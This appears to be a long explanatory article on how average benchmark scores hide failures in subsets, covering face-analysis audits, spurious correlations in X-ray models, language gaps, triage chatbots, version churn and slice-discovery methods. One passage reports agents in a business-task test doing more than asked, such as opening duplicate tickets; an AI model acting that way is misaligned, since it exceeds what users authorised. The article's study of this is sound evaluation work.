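Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people and accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Results by gender alone or skin type alone would have hidden much of the problem, since they also average over different groups. An older benchmark, IJB-A, would have hidden still more, because only 4.4% of the people in this US government collection of faces were darker-skinned women. With IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's error rates would give an overall accuracy of 97.8% instead of 93.7%.

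Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies from the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 8.66% and 6.60% overall, but 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women. The difference between the two groups of companies suggests that publishing results for subsets prompted the improvement, although five companies are too few to be sure.

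Similar gaps have appeared in face recognition, where software searches for a particular person. In tests of a system used by British police, the rate of false matches at one setting was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. According to the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says has no statistically significant bias.

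### Better on familiar data, worse on most new data

The chest drain is an example of a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that helps a model on the data it learned from but can cause errors on other data. Models that are more accurate on held-out examples from the familiar source are usually also more accurate on data from a new source. Researchers call this *accuracy on the line*, because the models fall roughly along a rising line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. Many took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare, since models that rely heavily on them would be expected to score well on familiar data and badly on new data.

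Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging often produces the rising line. They developed OODSelect, a procedure that searches the new data, called "out of distribution" (OOD) because it comes from a different source, for a subset on which the line falls.

1. Train a large number of models on the familiar data, with different architectures, starting points and settings. The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset.
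2. Measure each model's accuracy on familiar examples that it did not see in training.
3. Run every model on every new example and record a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
4. Choose a size *S* for the subset and give each new example *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1. A weight near 1 puts the example in the subset, and a weight near 0 leaves it out.
5. Adjust the weights step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

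corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + *λ*(*S* − Σ*s*ⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models. The second is a penalty that keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty. Before calculating the correlation, the researchers transform the accuracies so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more.

They use 60% of the models to select the examples and 20% to choose the best version of the selection. They then calculate the final correlation on the remaining 20%, which they did not use in the selection.

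In the most striking case, models trained on four collections of chest X-rays had to decide whether each of 71,433 images from a fifth collection showed any abnormality. The correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on all the new images was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 new images (77%), the correlation was about −0.60, so models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on that subset.

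Dilution hides a strong effect in a few units, but an average can also hide a weak effect in most of them. Suppose model B is 2 percentage points less accurate than model A on 77% of the images and 20 points more accurate on the other 23%. B's overall accuracy is then about 3 points higher, even though A is the better choice for most patients. B's large gain on the minority of images determines the average and hides its small loss on the majority.

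For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The values come from the paper's appendix, which gives a weaker correlation for the chest X-rays (−0.46) than the main text does. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, which makes the result less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| New data | Correlation on all examples | Share of examples in subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
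|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects in photographs | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

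Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't drive their results, which fits five of the seven rows. But the rank correlation is positive for the slides from hospital 5 and the sketches, so a few unusual models may have caused the apparent reversal in those two.

A negative correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by the models that score better on familiar data. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Her claim is too strong for the largest subsets. A correlation of −0.3 explains only 9% of the variance between models, so the best model on familiar data could easily be above average on such a subset. Her claim better fits a smaller set of 30,000 chest X-rays (42%), where the correlation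 was −0.99.

### Does a subset chosen to reverse the trend show a real failure?

OODSelect often finds examples that produce a negative correlation, which is unsurprising because it searches for them. A flexible enough search through 71,433 images could by chance find a subset that makes good models look bad. Salaudeen and colleagues give several answers to this objection.

Their main answer is that the reversal also appears in models they did not use to select the images. If the search had only exploited the random mistakes of particular models, the correlation would not have stayed negative for new ones. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two sets of models had entirely different architectures. Searches for subsets of different sizes also selected the same examples more often than chance would explain.

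They compared their subsets with random ones of the same size. For 55,000 randomly chosen chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.84, almost the same as for the full set. So leaving out some of the data is not enough to reverse the trend.

Another comparison tested whether OODSelect simply picks difficult images, using the ones that the most models got wrong. For the 1,000 most misclassified chest X-rays, the correlation was zero, compared with −0.93 for the 1,000 that OODSelect chose. With 7,500 images, the correlation was −0.44 for the most misclassified and −0.98 for OODSelect's choices. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Choosing the images least like the familiar data didn't reproduce it either.

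Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If an image has the wrong label, a good model will give the true answer and lose a point, while a model that guesses will often gain one. Mislabelled images can therefore produce a negative correlation even if the better models have no real weakness. Salaudeen and colleagues regard the comparison with the most misclassified images as evidence against this explanation. But that comparison mainly covers images that almost every model gets wrong, and label errors can also affect images on which models disagree.

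A smaller group within the 55,000 images may cause most of the reversal. Adding images on which all models do equally well barely changes a correlation, and the subset can even include some images that favour the better models, as long as the others outweigh them. The subset's correlation can therefore hide differences between its images, just as the overall correlation does.

It is unclear what the selected images have in common. The share of X-rays without any abnormality was almost the same in the subset as in the full data (39% and 38%), so the search did not simply favour one of the two answers. The category "Pleural Other", which covers certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, was more common in the subset (68% compared with 61%). The proportions of patients by sex and race and of images showing medical devices also differed significantly. These differences offer clues but don't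 identify what misled the models. For the photographs, the team used AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the results were unreliable. The descriptions for one set of everyday objects included "x-ray or radiographic".

Researchers also disagree about what counts as spurious. Some would call a pattern useful rather than spurious if it improves overall accuracy on new data. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that such a pattern can still harm the people in one subset. A benchmark that contains the same social biases as the training data may even give a higher score to a model that relies on them.

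The tests on separate models are good evidence that the reversal is real for these chest X-rays. They don't show that it would occur in other patients, because the researchers selected and tested the subset on the same images. The result also may not apply to general-purpose models. For models that learn from images and text and had no special training for these tasks, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as proof of robustness, because these models may have trained on both the familiar and the new data, or on neither.

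### Language models across languages and dialects

Evaluators of language models can often define subsets in advance, for example by language. One part of *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge, consists of the same 103 questions in 131 languages and dialects. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right. The current version includes results for models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of them averaged over 90% across languages, but no model got more than 33% right in Ekpeye or 37% in Idoma, two Nigerian languages.

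A model that scores 95% in 130 languages and 33% in one other still averages 94.5%. Chance can't explain such a low score, because the standard error for about 100 questions is only around 5 percentage points. The researchers chose the languages before they saw the results, so the objection to OODSelect doesn't apply.

The cause of the low scores is less certain. The questions began as machine translations from English, and native speakers had to correct the Ekpeye and Idoma versions far more than any others. Another part of the test uses two-choice questions that speakers wrote for their own language. The best model for Isoko, also a Nigerian language, scored 96% on these, compared with 60% on the translated questions. The lower score may therefore partly reflect the translation or the choice of questions. For Ekpeye, the best score on the two-choice questions was only 65%, and guessing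 would give 50%.

Failures can also extend across a whole region's languages. Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the study with downloadable weights, averaged 82.4% on the translated questions, but it scored 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of Sub-Saharan Africa. The overall average alone makes the model look adequate for both regions.

Accuracy can also differ between dialects of the same language. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested small, older models on benchmark questions reworded in several dialects of English. On questions that the models had answered correctly in standard American English, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English was 7 to 20 percentage points lower for MMLU and 5 to 16 points lower for BoolQ. Any rewording would probably have caused some decline, because a model can only lose points on questions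 it has already got right. But average accuracy was also lower on the full set of questions, which does not have this bias. The original benchmarks contain no questions in these dialects, so the failure does not affect their scores.

Two models can also rank differently depending on the subset. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared models by topic and found that 29.5% of model pairs switched order between science and the art and sports category. About half would switch if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank in one topic still helps predict its rank in the other. Some of the switches may be between models that are almost equally good.

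### Medical advice by urgency

For medical advice, the most important subset is usually the patients in the most danger. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested how well three chatbots judged the urgency of breathing problems. The table shows how often their advice was acceptable. The last column is calculated from the other two.

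| Chatbot | All 150 answers | 50 high-risk answers | Other 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 84% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 72% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 62% | 82% |

All three chatbots did worse on high-risk cases, although the difference for ChatGPT-5.5 is small enough to be chance. The chatbots ranked in the same order on high-risk cases as they did overall, so the overall score was a reasonable guide to which one to choose, but it overstated how safe the weaker ones were.

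Another test found a much larger gap. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's health service 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. For the 30 cases with a single correct level, its overall accuracy was about 66%. Accuracy was 93.0% for patients who should see a doctor within weeks, 76.9% for those who should see one within a day or two, 48.4% for emergencies, and 35.2% for patients who could stay at home.

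The result for emergencies is also an average over very different cases. It comes from 64 answers about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The service underestimated the urgency in 28 of the 32 answers about asthma, but only 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis. It never did so in a further 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions. The evidence therefore points to a failure on emergencies that are still developing, and most of it comes from one asthma scenario.

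Part of the failure may also come from the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated the original cases while varying the question wording and answer format separately. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a free conversation might produce more cautious, conditional advice. For example, a chatbot might tell someone with asthma to see a doctor tomorrow, but to go to hospital at once if their breathing gets worse. The score leaves out that warning when the chatbot has to choose a single level of urgency.

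## Gains and losses that cancel inside an unchanged score

A weak subset lowers a model's average at least slightly, but when a new version replaces an old one, gains on some items can cancel losses on others and leave the average unchanged. Suppose both versions answer 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, but the new one gets 500 wrong that the old one got right, and 500 right that the old one got wrong. Both versions score 90%, but a company whose software relied on the old answers to some of those 1,000 questions would soon notice the change.

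Researchers call an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it a *negative flip*. *MUSCLE* (2024) measures these flips as a share of all items. If a share *g* of the items goes from wrong to right and a share *l* goes from right to wrong, the score changes by *g* − *l*, while the churn is *g* + *l*. The share of items lost is therefore

*l* = (churn − change in score) / 2

If a model's score rises by 2 points with a churn of 2%, the new version still answers correctly every item the old one did, but if the churn is 12%, it has gained 7% of the items and lost 5%. Someone who knows only the change in score can't tell these cases apart. Developers face the same problem when they revise the instructions they give a model, which is why *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) measures churn after each revision.

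### How randomness imitates change

Churn is hard to measure because some changes are random. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. If an evaluator asks two identical copies of it once each, one will be right and the other wrong 42% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. Real changes can also go unnoticed. If an update lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 60%, an evaluator who asks each version once will see a right answer become wrong only 36% of the time.

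In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked four small open-weight models the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each to separate real changes from random ones. The score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Cacioli borrowed a rule that psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. Under this rule, a change in either direction is reliable if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. By this measure, 21% of the items changed between the Llama versions and 28% between the Qwen versions, some for the better and some for the worse.

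Cacioli then compared single answers from the two Llama models, with the randomness in their choice of words switched off. This method missed 179 of the 425 items that had changed reliably, or 42%. It also flagged 329 items as changed, of which 83 (25%) had not changed reliably. Those 83 are about 5% of all the unchanged items, not 25% as Cacioli describes them.

Ten answers per item is still a small sample. By Cacioli's stated threshold, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable for Llama, but a model with a constant 50% chance of getting an item right would show a shift at least that large about half the time. So some of the changes found with ten answers but not with one may not have been real.

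### Fifty answers to each question

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) used more answers and a stricter rule, and they tested commercial models, which companies have to replace with a successor when the vendor retires them. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 items: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and all 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They gave each model each item 50 times with the same settings, for a total of 135,000 answers.

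An item had to meet two conditions to count as reliably changed.

1. The difference between the two versions had to be statistically significant. Xu and Wu used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of so uneven a split if the correct answers had fallen to the two versions at random. They then applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%.
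2. The share of correct answers had to differ by at least 20 percentage points.

The second condition made little difference. When Xu and Wu lowered the minimum to 10 points, the share of changed items rose by at most two percentage points on any benchmark.

They also checked how often the procedure would find changes where none existed. For each item, they mixed the 100 answers from two versions, split them at random into two groups of 50 and applied the whole rule again. In at least 95% of 1,000 shuffles, no item on a benchmark counted as changed. The correction for false alarms should produce this result when nothing has changed, so the check mainly confirms that the procedure works as intended. When some items have changed, up to about one in twenty of the flagged items may still be false alarms.

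| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
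| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both gains and losses. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, doing reliably better on 34 prompts and reliably worse on 25. Even the 7.3-point gain on Omni-MATH hard came with losses on six problems out of 100. A company that switched whenever the score rose would have accepted six of these nine changes, and in each of the six, performance fell on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items.

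Gains can also disappear at the next upgrade. On Omni-MATH hard, accuracy changed reliably on 23% of the problems in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but it differed on only 15% between the first and last models. The pattern is clearest on the five problems rated most difficult, where average accuracy rose from 37% to 60% and then fell to 39%.

Xu and Wu's data also show that a single answer reveals little. For each item and model, Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random. Across the nine comparisons, these single answers showed no difference for 232 of the 457 reliable changes and pointed in the wrong direction for another 18. Only 207 of their 396 flips matched a reliable change in the same direction.

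### Which items can change at all

The amount of churn depends heavily on the benchmark, because an item that every version always passes or always fails can't change. Xu and Wu therefore tried 30 items from each of eleven benchmarks and looked for items that at least one of the three models got right between 10% and 90% of the time. These made up 43% of the sample for SuperGPQA, 57% for IFBench and 70% for Omni-MATH hard, but only 7% for MMLU-Pro. Xu and Wu kept the best benchmark in each category but did not remove individual items, so between 54% and 80% of the items in each comparison were still practically unchanged.

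The same upgrades would probably have produced much less churn on a benchmark like MMLU-Pro, so Xu and Wu present their figures as estimates for informative benchmarks, not for everyday use. Removing individual items would have affected measured churn even more, as Cacioli's Qwen results show. The 560 items that changed reliably were 28% of the full set of 2,000, but 86% of those left after Cacioli excluded the items that both versions always passed or always failed.

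### Losses that depend on the scoring rule

IFBench's strict scoring checks each answer exactly as the model wrote it, while its loose scoring first removes certain formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points but the loose score fell by only 0.04, so Sol's overall loss comes almost entirely from formatting. A person reading the answer may not care, but a program that expects an exact format may fail.

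The 0.04-point fall in the loose score is also an average, so it doesn't show that Sol follows instructions as well as GPT-5.5 did on every prompt. Xu and Wu classified individual prompts only by their strict scores.

### Identical scores after compression

Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, then report that its accuracy has hardly changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses public records of item results to make 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy. But in 128 of those 145, the compressed model got some items wrong that the original got right, and an equal number right that the original got wrong. Across all 145, the median share of items whose result changed was 7.2%.

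In the most extreme case, an early compressed model and its original each answered 85 of 198 high-school geography questions correctly. After compression, 34 correct answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became correct, so about a third of the results changed. Singh warns that this case illustrates the mechanism but not its typical size, because exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a small test. If each of the 68 changed answers had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the chance of an exact tie would have been about 10%.

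Singh's collection isn't a representative sample of compressed models. Most are models from 2023 that volunteers compressed and someone chose to submit to a public leaderboard, and the rest come from a single vendor that tested its own releases. Median churn was 4.8% for the vendor's newer models and 13.7% for the 2023 models. The typical change in score was also smaller for the vendor's models, so median churn was about five times the median change in score in both groups. Each model has only one recorded result per item, so where answers vary between runs, the churn includes random changes.

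Churn also determines how many items an evaluator needs to show that two models are equally accurate. Singh's formula for showing that they differ by less than a margin *m*, with 80% power if their true accuracy is the same, is approximately

*n* = 6.18 × churn / *m*²

With a churn of 12%, the median in the collection, a margin of 2 percentage points requires about 1,850 items, and halving the margin requires four times as many. In 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, there were too few data to show either a difference or equivalence within 2 points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged. None included item results for the tasks in question or a threshold, set in advance, for how large a difference would matter.

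Very similar models are the hardest to compare by their scores. In a controlled experiment, Singh compressed the same model by two methods and gave both versions 1,000 mathematical word problems. Their average scores differed by 0.58 points, but one version did better on 9.1% of the problems and the other did better on 8.5%. Singh chose this example because it is easy to read, and notes that it is the most extreme of eight. In five of the eight, changing the sample texts used during compression could reverse which method scored higher.

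Singh also found that the choice of scoring rule had a larger effect than any compression in the study. Two standard rules for extracting the final number from the same answers gave accuracies of 23% and 57%. The stricter rule rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign.

### One behaviour gets worse

The changes so far are spread over many items with no obvious connection, but Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, found a decline in one identifiable behaviour. They scored models from 1 to 10 on nine aspects of emotional support, including *advice restraint*, which means listening without offering solutions the person hasn't asked for. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the advice restraint score fell by 2.44 points, while the average of all nine fell by only 0.32.

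Most of this is dilution, since a fall of 2.44 in one of nine equally weighted scores lowers the average by 0.27. Gains in two other scores, for recalling what the person said earlier and responding to it specifically, raised the average by only about 0.09. A reader would therefore have seen a small general decline rather than no change.

The evidence comes from 26 simulated conversations in which one AI model played the person seeking support and another scored the answers. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.67 to 3.17 points, so chance variation between conversations is unlikely to explain it. Whether people would have scored the answers the same way is less certain. When Huang and colleagues applied their scoring to real support conversations, the scores of several AI judges correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings.

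The decline in advice restraint was also the only one of more than a point across 26 transitions between successive models. It was easy to reverse, so GPT-5 could evidently still hold back but didn't do so by default. An instruction to reflect and validate rather than advise raised its score by 3.46 points according to the main AI judge, and by about 1.6 according to two others.

### Do the worsened items have anything in common?

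Scattered losses can matter even if they have no common cause. Someone who asks a wide variety of questions may gain as often as they lose, but a company that has tested its software on particular prompts may find that some no longer work. These losses would be a concentrated failure only if the worsened items shared a property, so that a user who relies on items with that property would meet the failure repeatedly.

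Comparing the worsened items with a random draw can show whether the losses are clustered. Suppose 25 of 500 items get worse, and 50 of the 500 are about medicine. If the losses are random, two or three should be in medicine. Ten would be strong evidence of a cluster, because fewer than one in 10,000 random draws would include that many.

Xu and Wu don't report such a test, but they give average scores for each discipline in SuperGPQA. In the larger disciplines, the averages changed little or mostly rose. Science, with 180 questions, went from 62.8% to 63.4% and then 62.9%. Medicine, with 57, fell by 3.2 points in the first upgrade and rose by 6.2 in the second. The largest fall, 27.5 points in military science, is based on only four questions. The losses therefore don't seem to be concentrated in particular subjects, although they could share something that the subject labels don't capture.

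Cacioli found that the changes depended only weakly on the subject. Llama 3.1 lost more physics questions than it gained, and Qwen 3 did the same in law. The link between subject and direction of change was 0.12 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The changes in the two families were also almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so the losses were not simply due to a few unstable questions.

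Another possibility is that updates break the answers the old model was least sure of. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this on five updates of small open-weight models by measuring how well low confidence in the old model separated the answers that broke from those that stayed correct. They used the same AUC measure as the X-ray studies, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but between 0.44 and 0.64 on a set of programming tasks. Low-confidence multiple-choice answers were therefore more likely to break, as they would be after almost any change to a model, but this doesn't identify a kind of question for users to avoid.

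Other comparisons have found losses on questions of the same kind. *Eureka* (2024) examined the change from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on searches for books that meet certain conditions. When the title had to start or end with particular letters, the completeness of the lists fell more often than it rose with the new model. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024), three models from different companies were within 0.4% of each other in overall accuracy. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. With hundreds of skills to compare, some large gaps will appear by chance. The researchers therefore checked whether the differences held for new questions, and sending each question to the model strongest on the relevant skills raised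 accuracy by 3%.

Items that get worse can also share a cause rather than a topic. When developers gave AI agents extra written guidance, or "skills", for office tasks, the agents began to fail some tasks they had previously completed. *The Regression Tax* (2026) traces 59 of 81 such failures to agents that consulted a skill and then started from the wrong information, such as the wrong table.

A common cause also appeared when the GPT-5.6 models worked as agents. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares them with GPT-5.5 on 711 business tasks, such as processing a refund, with five attempts at each. The new models scored 3.7 to 8.7 points lower. Toloka examined all 123 cases in which GPT-5.5 had succeeded at least four times and a GPT-5.6 model at most once. In 39 to 43 of them, the new model did too much, for example by opening a duplicate ticket, and in another 30 or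 31 it entered a wrong value. Toloka says these two causes account for two-thirds of the cases, but the counts give 56% to 60%. The causes are also less certain because they were assigned by an AI model that could see the grades. Toloka tested the two generations months apart, so unseen changes in OpenAI's service could have contributed to the lower scores.

Toloka also found opposite changes that nearly cancelled when Sol spent more effort on reasoning. Sol's score for following policy and completing every step rose by 1.3 points, but it left unwanted extra records more often, by about the same amount. The share of tasks it completed correctly rose by only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

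The tendency to do too much appeared across airlines, travel, logistics and other industries. Results by industry would show that Sol declined in five of the six and improved in manufacturing, but not the shared cause, which Toloka found by reading what the agents had done.

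## Finding the failing subset without inventing one

Toloka found shared causes by examining 123 failures, but an evaluator with thousands of failures cannot read them all. The evaluator can instead sort the items into subsets and look for a weak one. The subsets can come from a person's list, a clustering algorithm or descriptions of the skills each item requires. With any of these methods, an evaluator who checks enough subsets will find some with low scores, even if the model has no particular weakness.

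### Subsets named in advance

The simplest method is to choose the subsets in advance and label every item, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in their audit of face analysis. A short list of subsets produces few false alarms, but the labelling is slow and the list may leave out the failing subset.

People can label fewer items if a program chooses which ones they look at. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this on errors in detecting toxic comments in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. The most effective programs selected the comments whose grouping was most uncertain. On several subsets, they reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. The experiment measured how much labelling the method saves, but it didn't test whether the method can discover something unexpected, because people had defined the subsets beforehand.

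### Clusters of similar inputs

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and similar inputs usually get similar numbers. An algorithm can therefore use embeddings to group images that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this with mixed success. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea in three steps.

1. Compute the embeddings with a model that learned from images and text together, so that a picture and a matching description get similar numbers.
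2. Form clusters from the embeddings, the correct labels and the tested model's predictions, so that the members of a cluster look alike and tend to go wrong in the same way.
3. Describe each cluster with text whose embedding is close to it.

To measure how often this succeeds, the team built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain waves. In each case, the model did badly on at least one known subset because such examples were rare in training, had unreliable labels, or lacked a feature that usually accompanied the right answer. Domino identified 36% of these subsets, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. Domino also produced the subset's exact name in 35% of cases.

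An evaluator using Domino would therefore miss almost two thirds of such failures. The true rate may be somewhat better, because a trained model can have other weak subsets, and finding those does not count as a success. For this reason, the team also simulated models whose other errors were random.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. It looks for the concepts that most affect the wrong answers and clusters the errors by the model's predictions for them. The table compares *CB-SLICE* with Domino on data with known weak groups. "Top ten" is the share of a cluster's ten most typical members that belong to the known group, and "whole cluster" is the share of all its members that do.

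| Known weak groups | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole cluster | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on water, water birds on land | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
| Two unusual pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

Someone who looked only at the ten most typical members of each Domino cluster would overestimate how well the clusters match the real groups. Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE does better because it clusters only errors, while the other methods mix in correct answers. But a cluster of errors doesn't show how often the model fails on similar inputs. For example, the model still classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In one cluster of errors, it had also misjudged the bird's size. CB-SLICE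 needs concept labels and a specially built model, so an outside evaluator could not use it directly on a commercial chatbot.

These success rates may not carry over to language models. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing tests mostly cover image classification and simplified spurious correlations. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), earlier methods also covered a few narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

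### Trees of skills

For language models, evaluators can group questions by the skills they require. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do this automatically.

1. A language model describes the skill that each item tests, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. Another model converts each description into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups, divides those groups again, and continues until each branch ends in a single item.
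4. A language model summarizes each group's skills, working from the smallest groups upward.

EvalTree then tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if every large enough subgroup is also below the threshold. So if a model is weak at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, EvalTree reports abstract algebra instead of the broader group that contains both. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems that involve counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric figures.

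Zeng and colleagues used one part of each benchmark to find weaknesses and another to check them. In the groups that EvalTree had identified as weak, accuracy on the new items was generally below the threshold, so most of these weaknesses were not due to chance in the first part. They also simulated results with ten known weaknesses, which EvalTree identified more accurately than two other methods did. Additional training data chosen to target the weaknesses raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general.

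The tree places each item only once, by the skill it tests. If a model failed whenever a problem mixed two units of measurement, its errors might fall across algebra, geometry and arithmetic, and no branch would look especially weak. An evaluator could build another tree from descriptions of how the questions are worded, but only after suspecting that the wording mattered.

A fault in the benchmark can also produce a weak branch. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of requests about sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

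### Missing labels and unusual images

Evaluators sometimes know which properties matter but have no record of them. A hospital may not have stored the patient's age or the quality of the image, for example. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that infers such properties from the image itself. It uses a small labelled set to correct the inferred probabilities, then gives most weight to properties that it can infer reliably and that are related to errors. On retinal photographs, labelling 2% to 5% of the data gave most of the benefit.

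CAPRA's groups agreed with the property most closely linked to failure for 83.3% of retinal images, 81.7% of skin images and 70.5% of chest X-rays. Its advantage was not consistent, since ordinary clustering of the images agreed slightly more often on chest X-rays (72.2%).

Wrong labels make the difference between groups look smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on sharp images and 60% on blurred ones, and half the images are blurred. If an evaluator's labels are right 70% of the time, the model's accuracy will be 81% on images labelled sharp and 69% on those labelled blurred, a gap of 12 points instead of 30. CAPRA accounts for uncertainty in its labels, but it can only look for properties that someone has named.

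In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) look for differences in how machines produced and processed the images. They split each X-ray into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe fine detail and grain. They then calculate the average strength at each frequency and cluster images by the shape of the resulting curve, which requires no patient records. Classification performance varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and shares of diseased patients, sometimes nearly twice as much, which suggests that frequency is related to errors.

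Halimi and colleagues' most striking example is less well supported. When the program looked for fluid around the lungs in one collection, its AUC was 0.645 in the worst group, compared with 0.824 to 0.863 in groups defined by age, sex and camera position. The 0.645 matches the result for "outliers", a group that pools all clusters with fewer than ten images, so its members may have little in common. Across nine comparisons, outliers did worse than average in seven and better in two. The researchers do not report checking the 0.645 on separate images from the same source.

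### The price of searching

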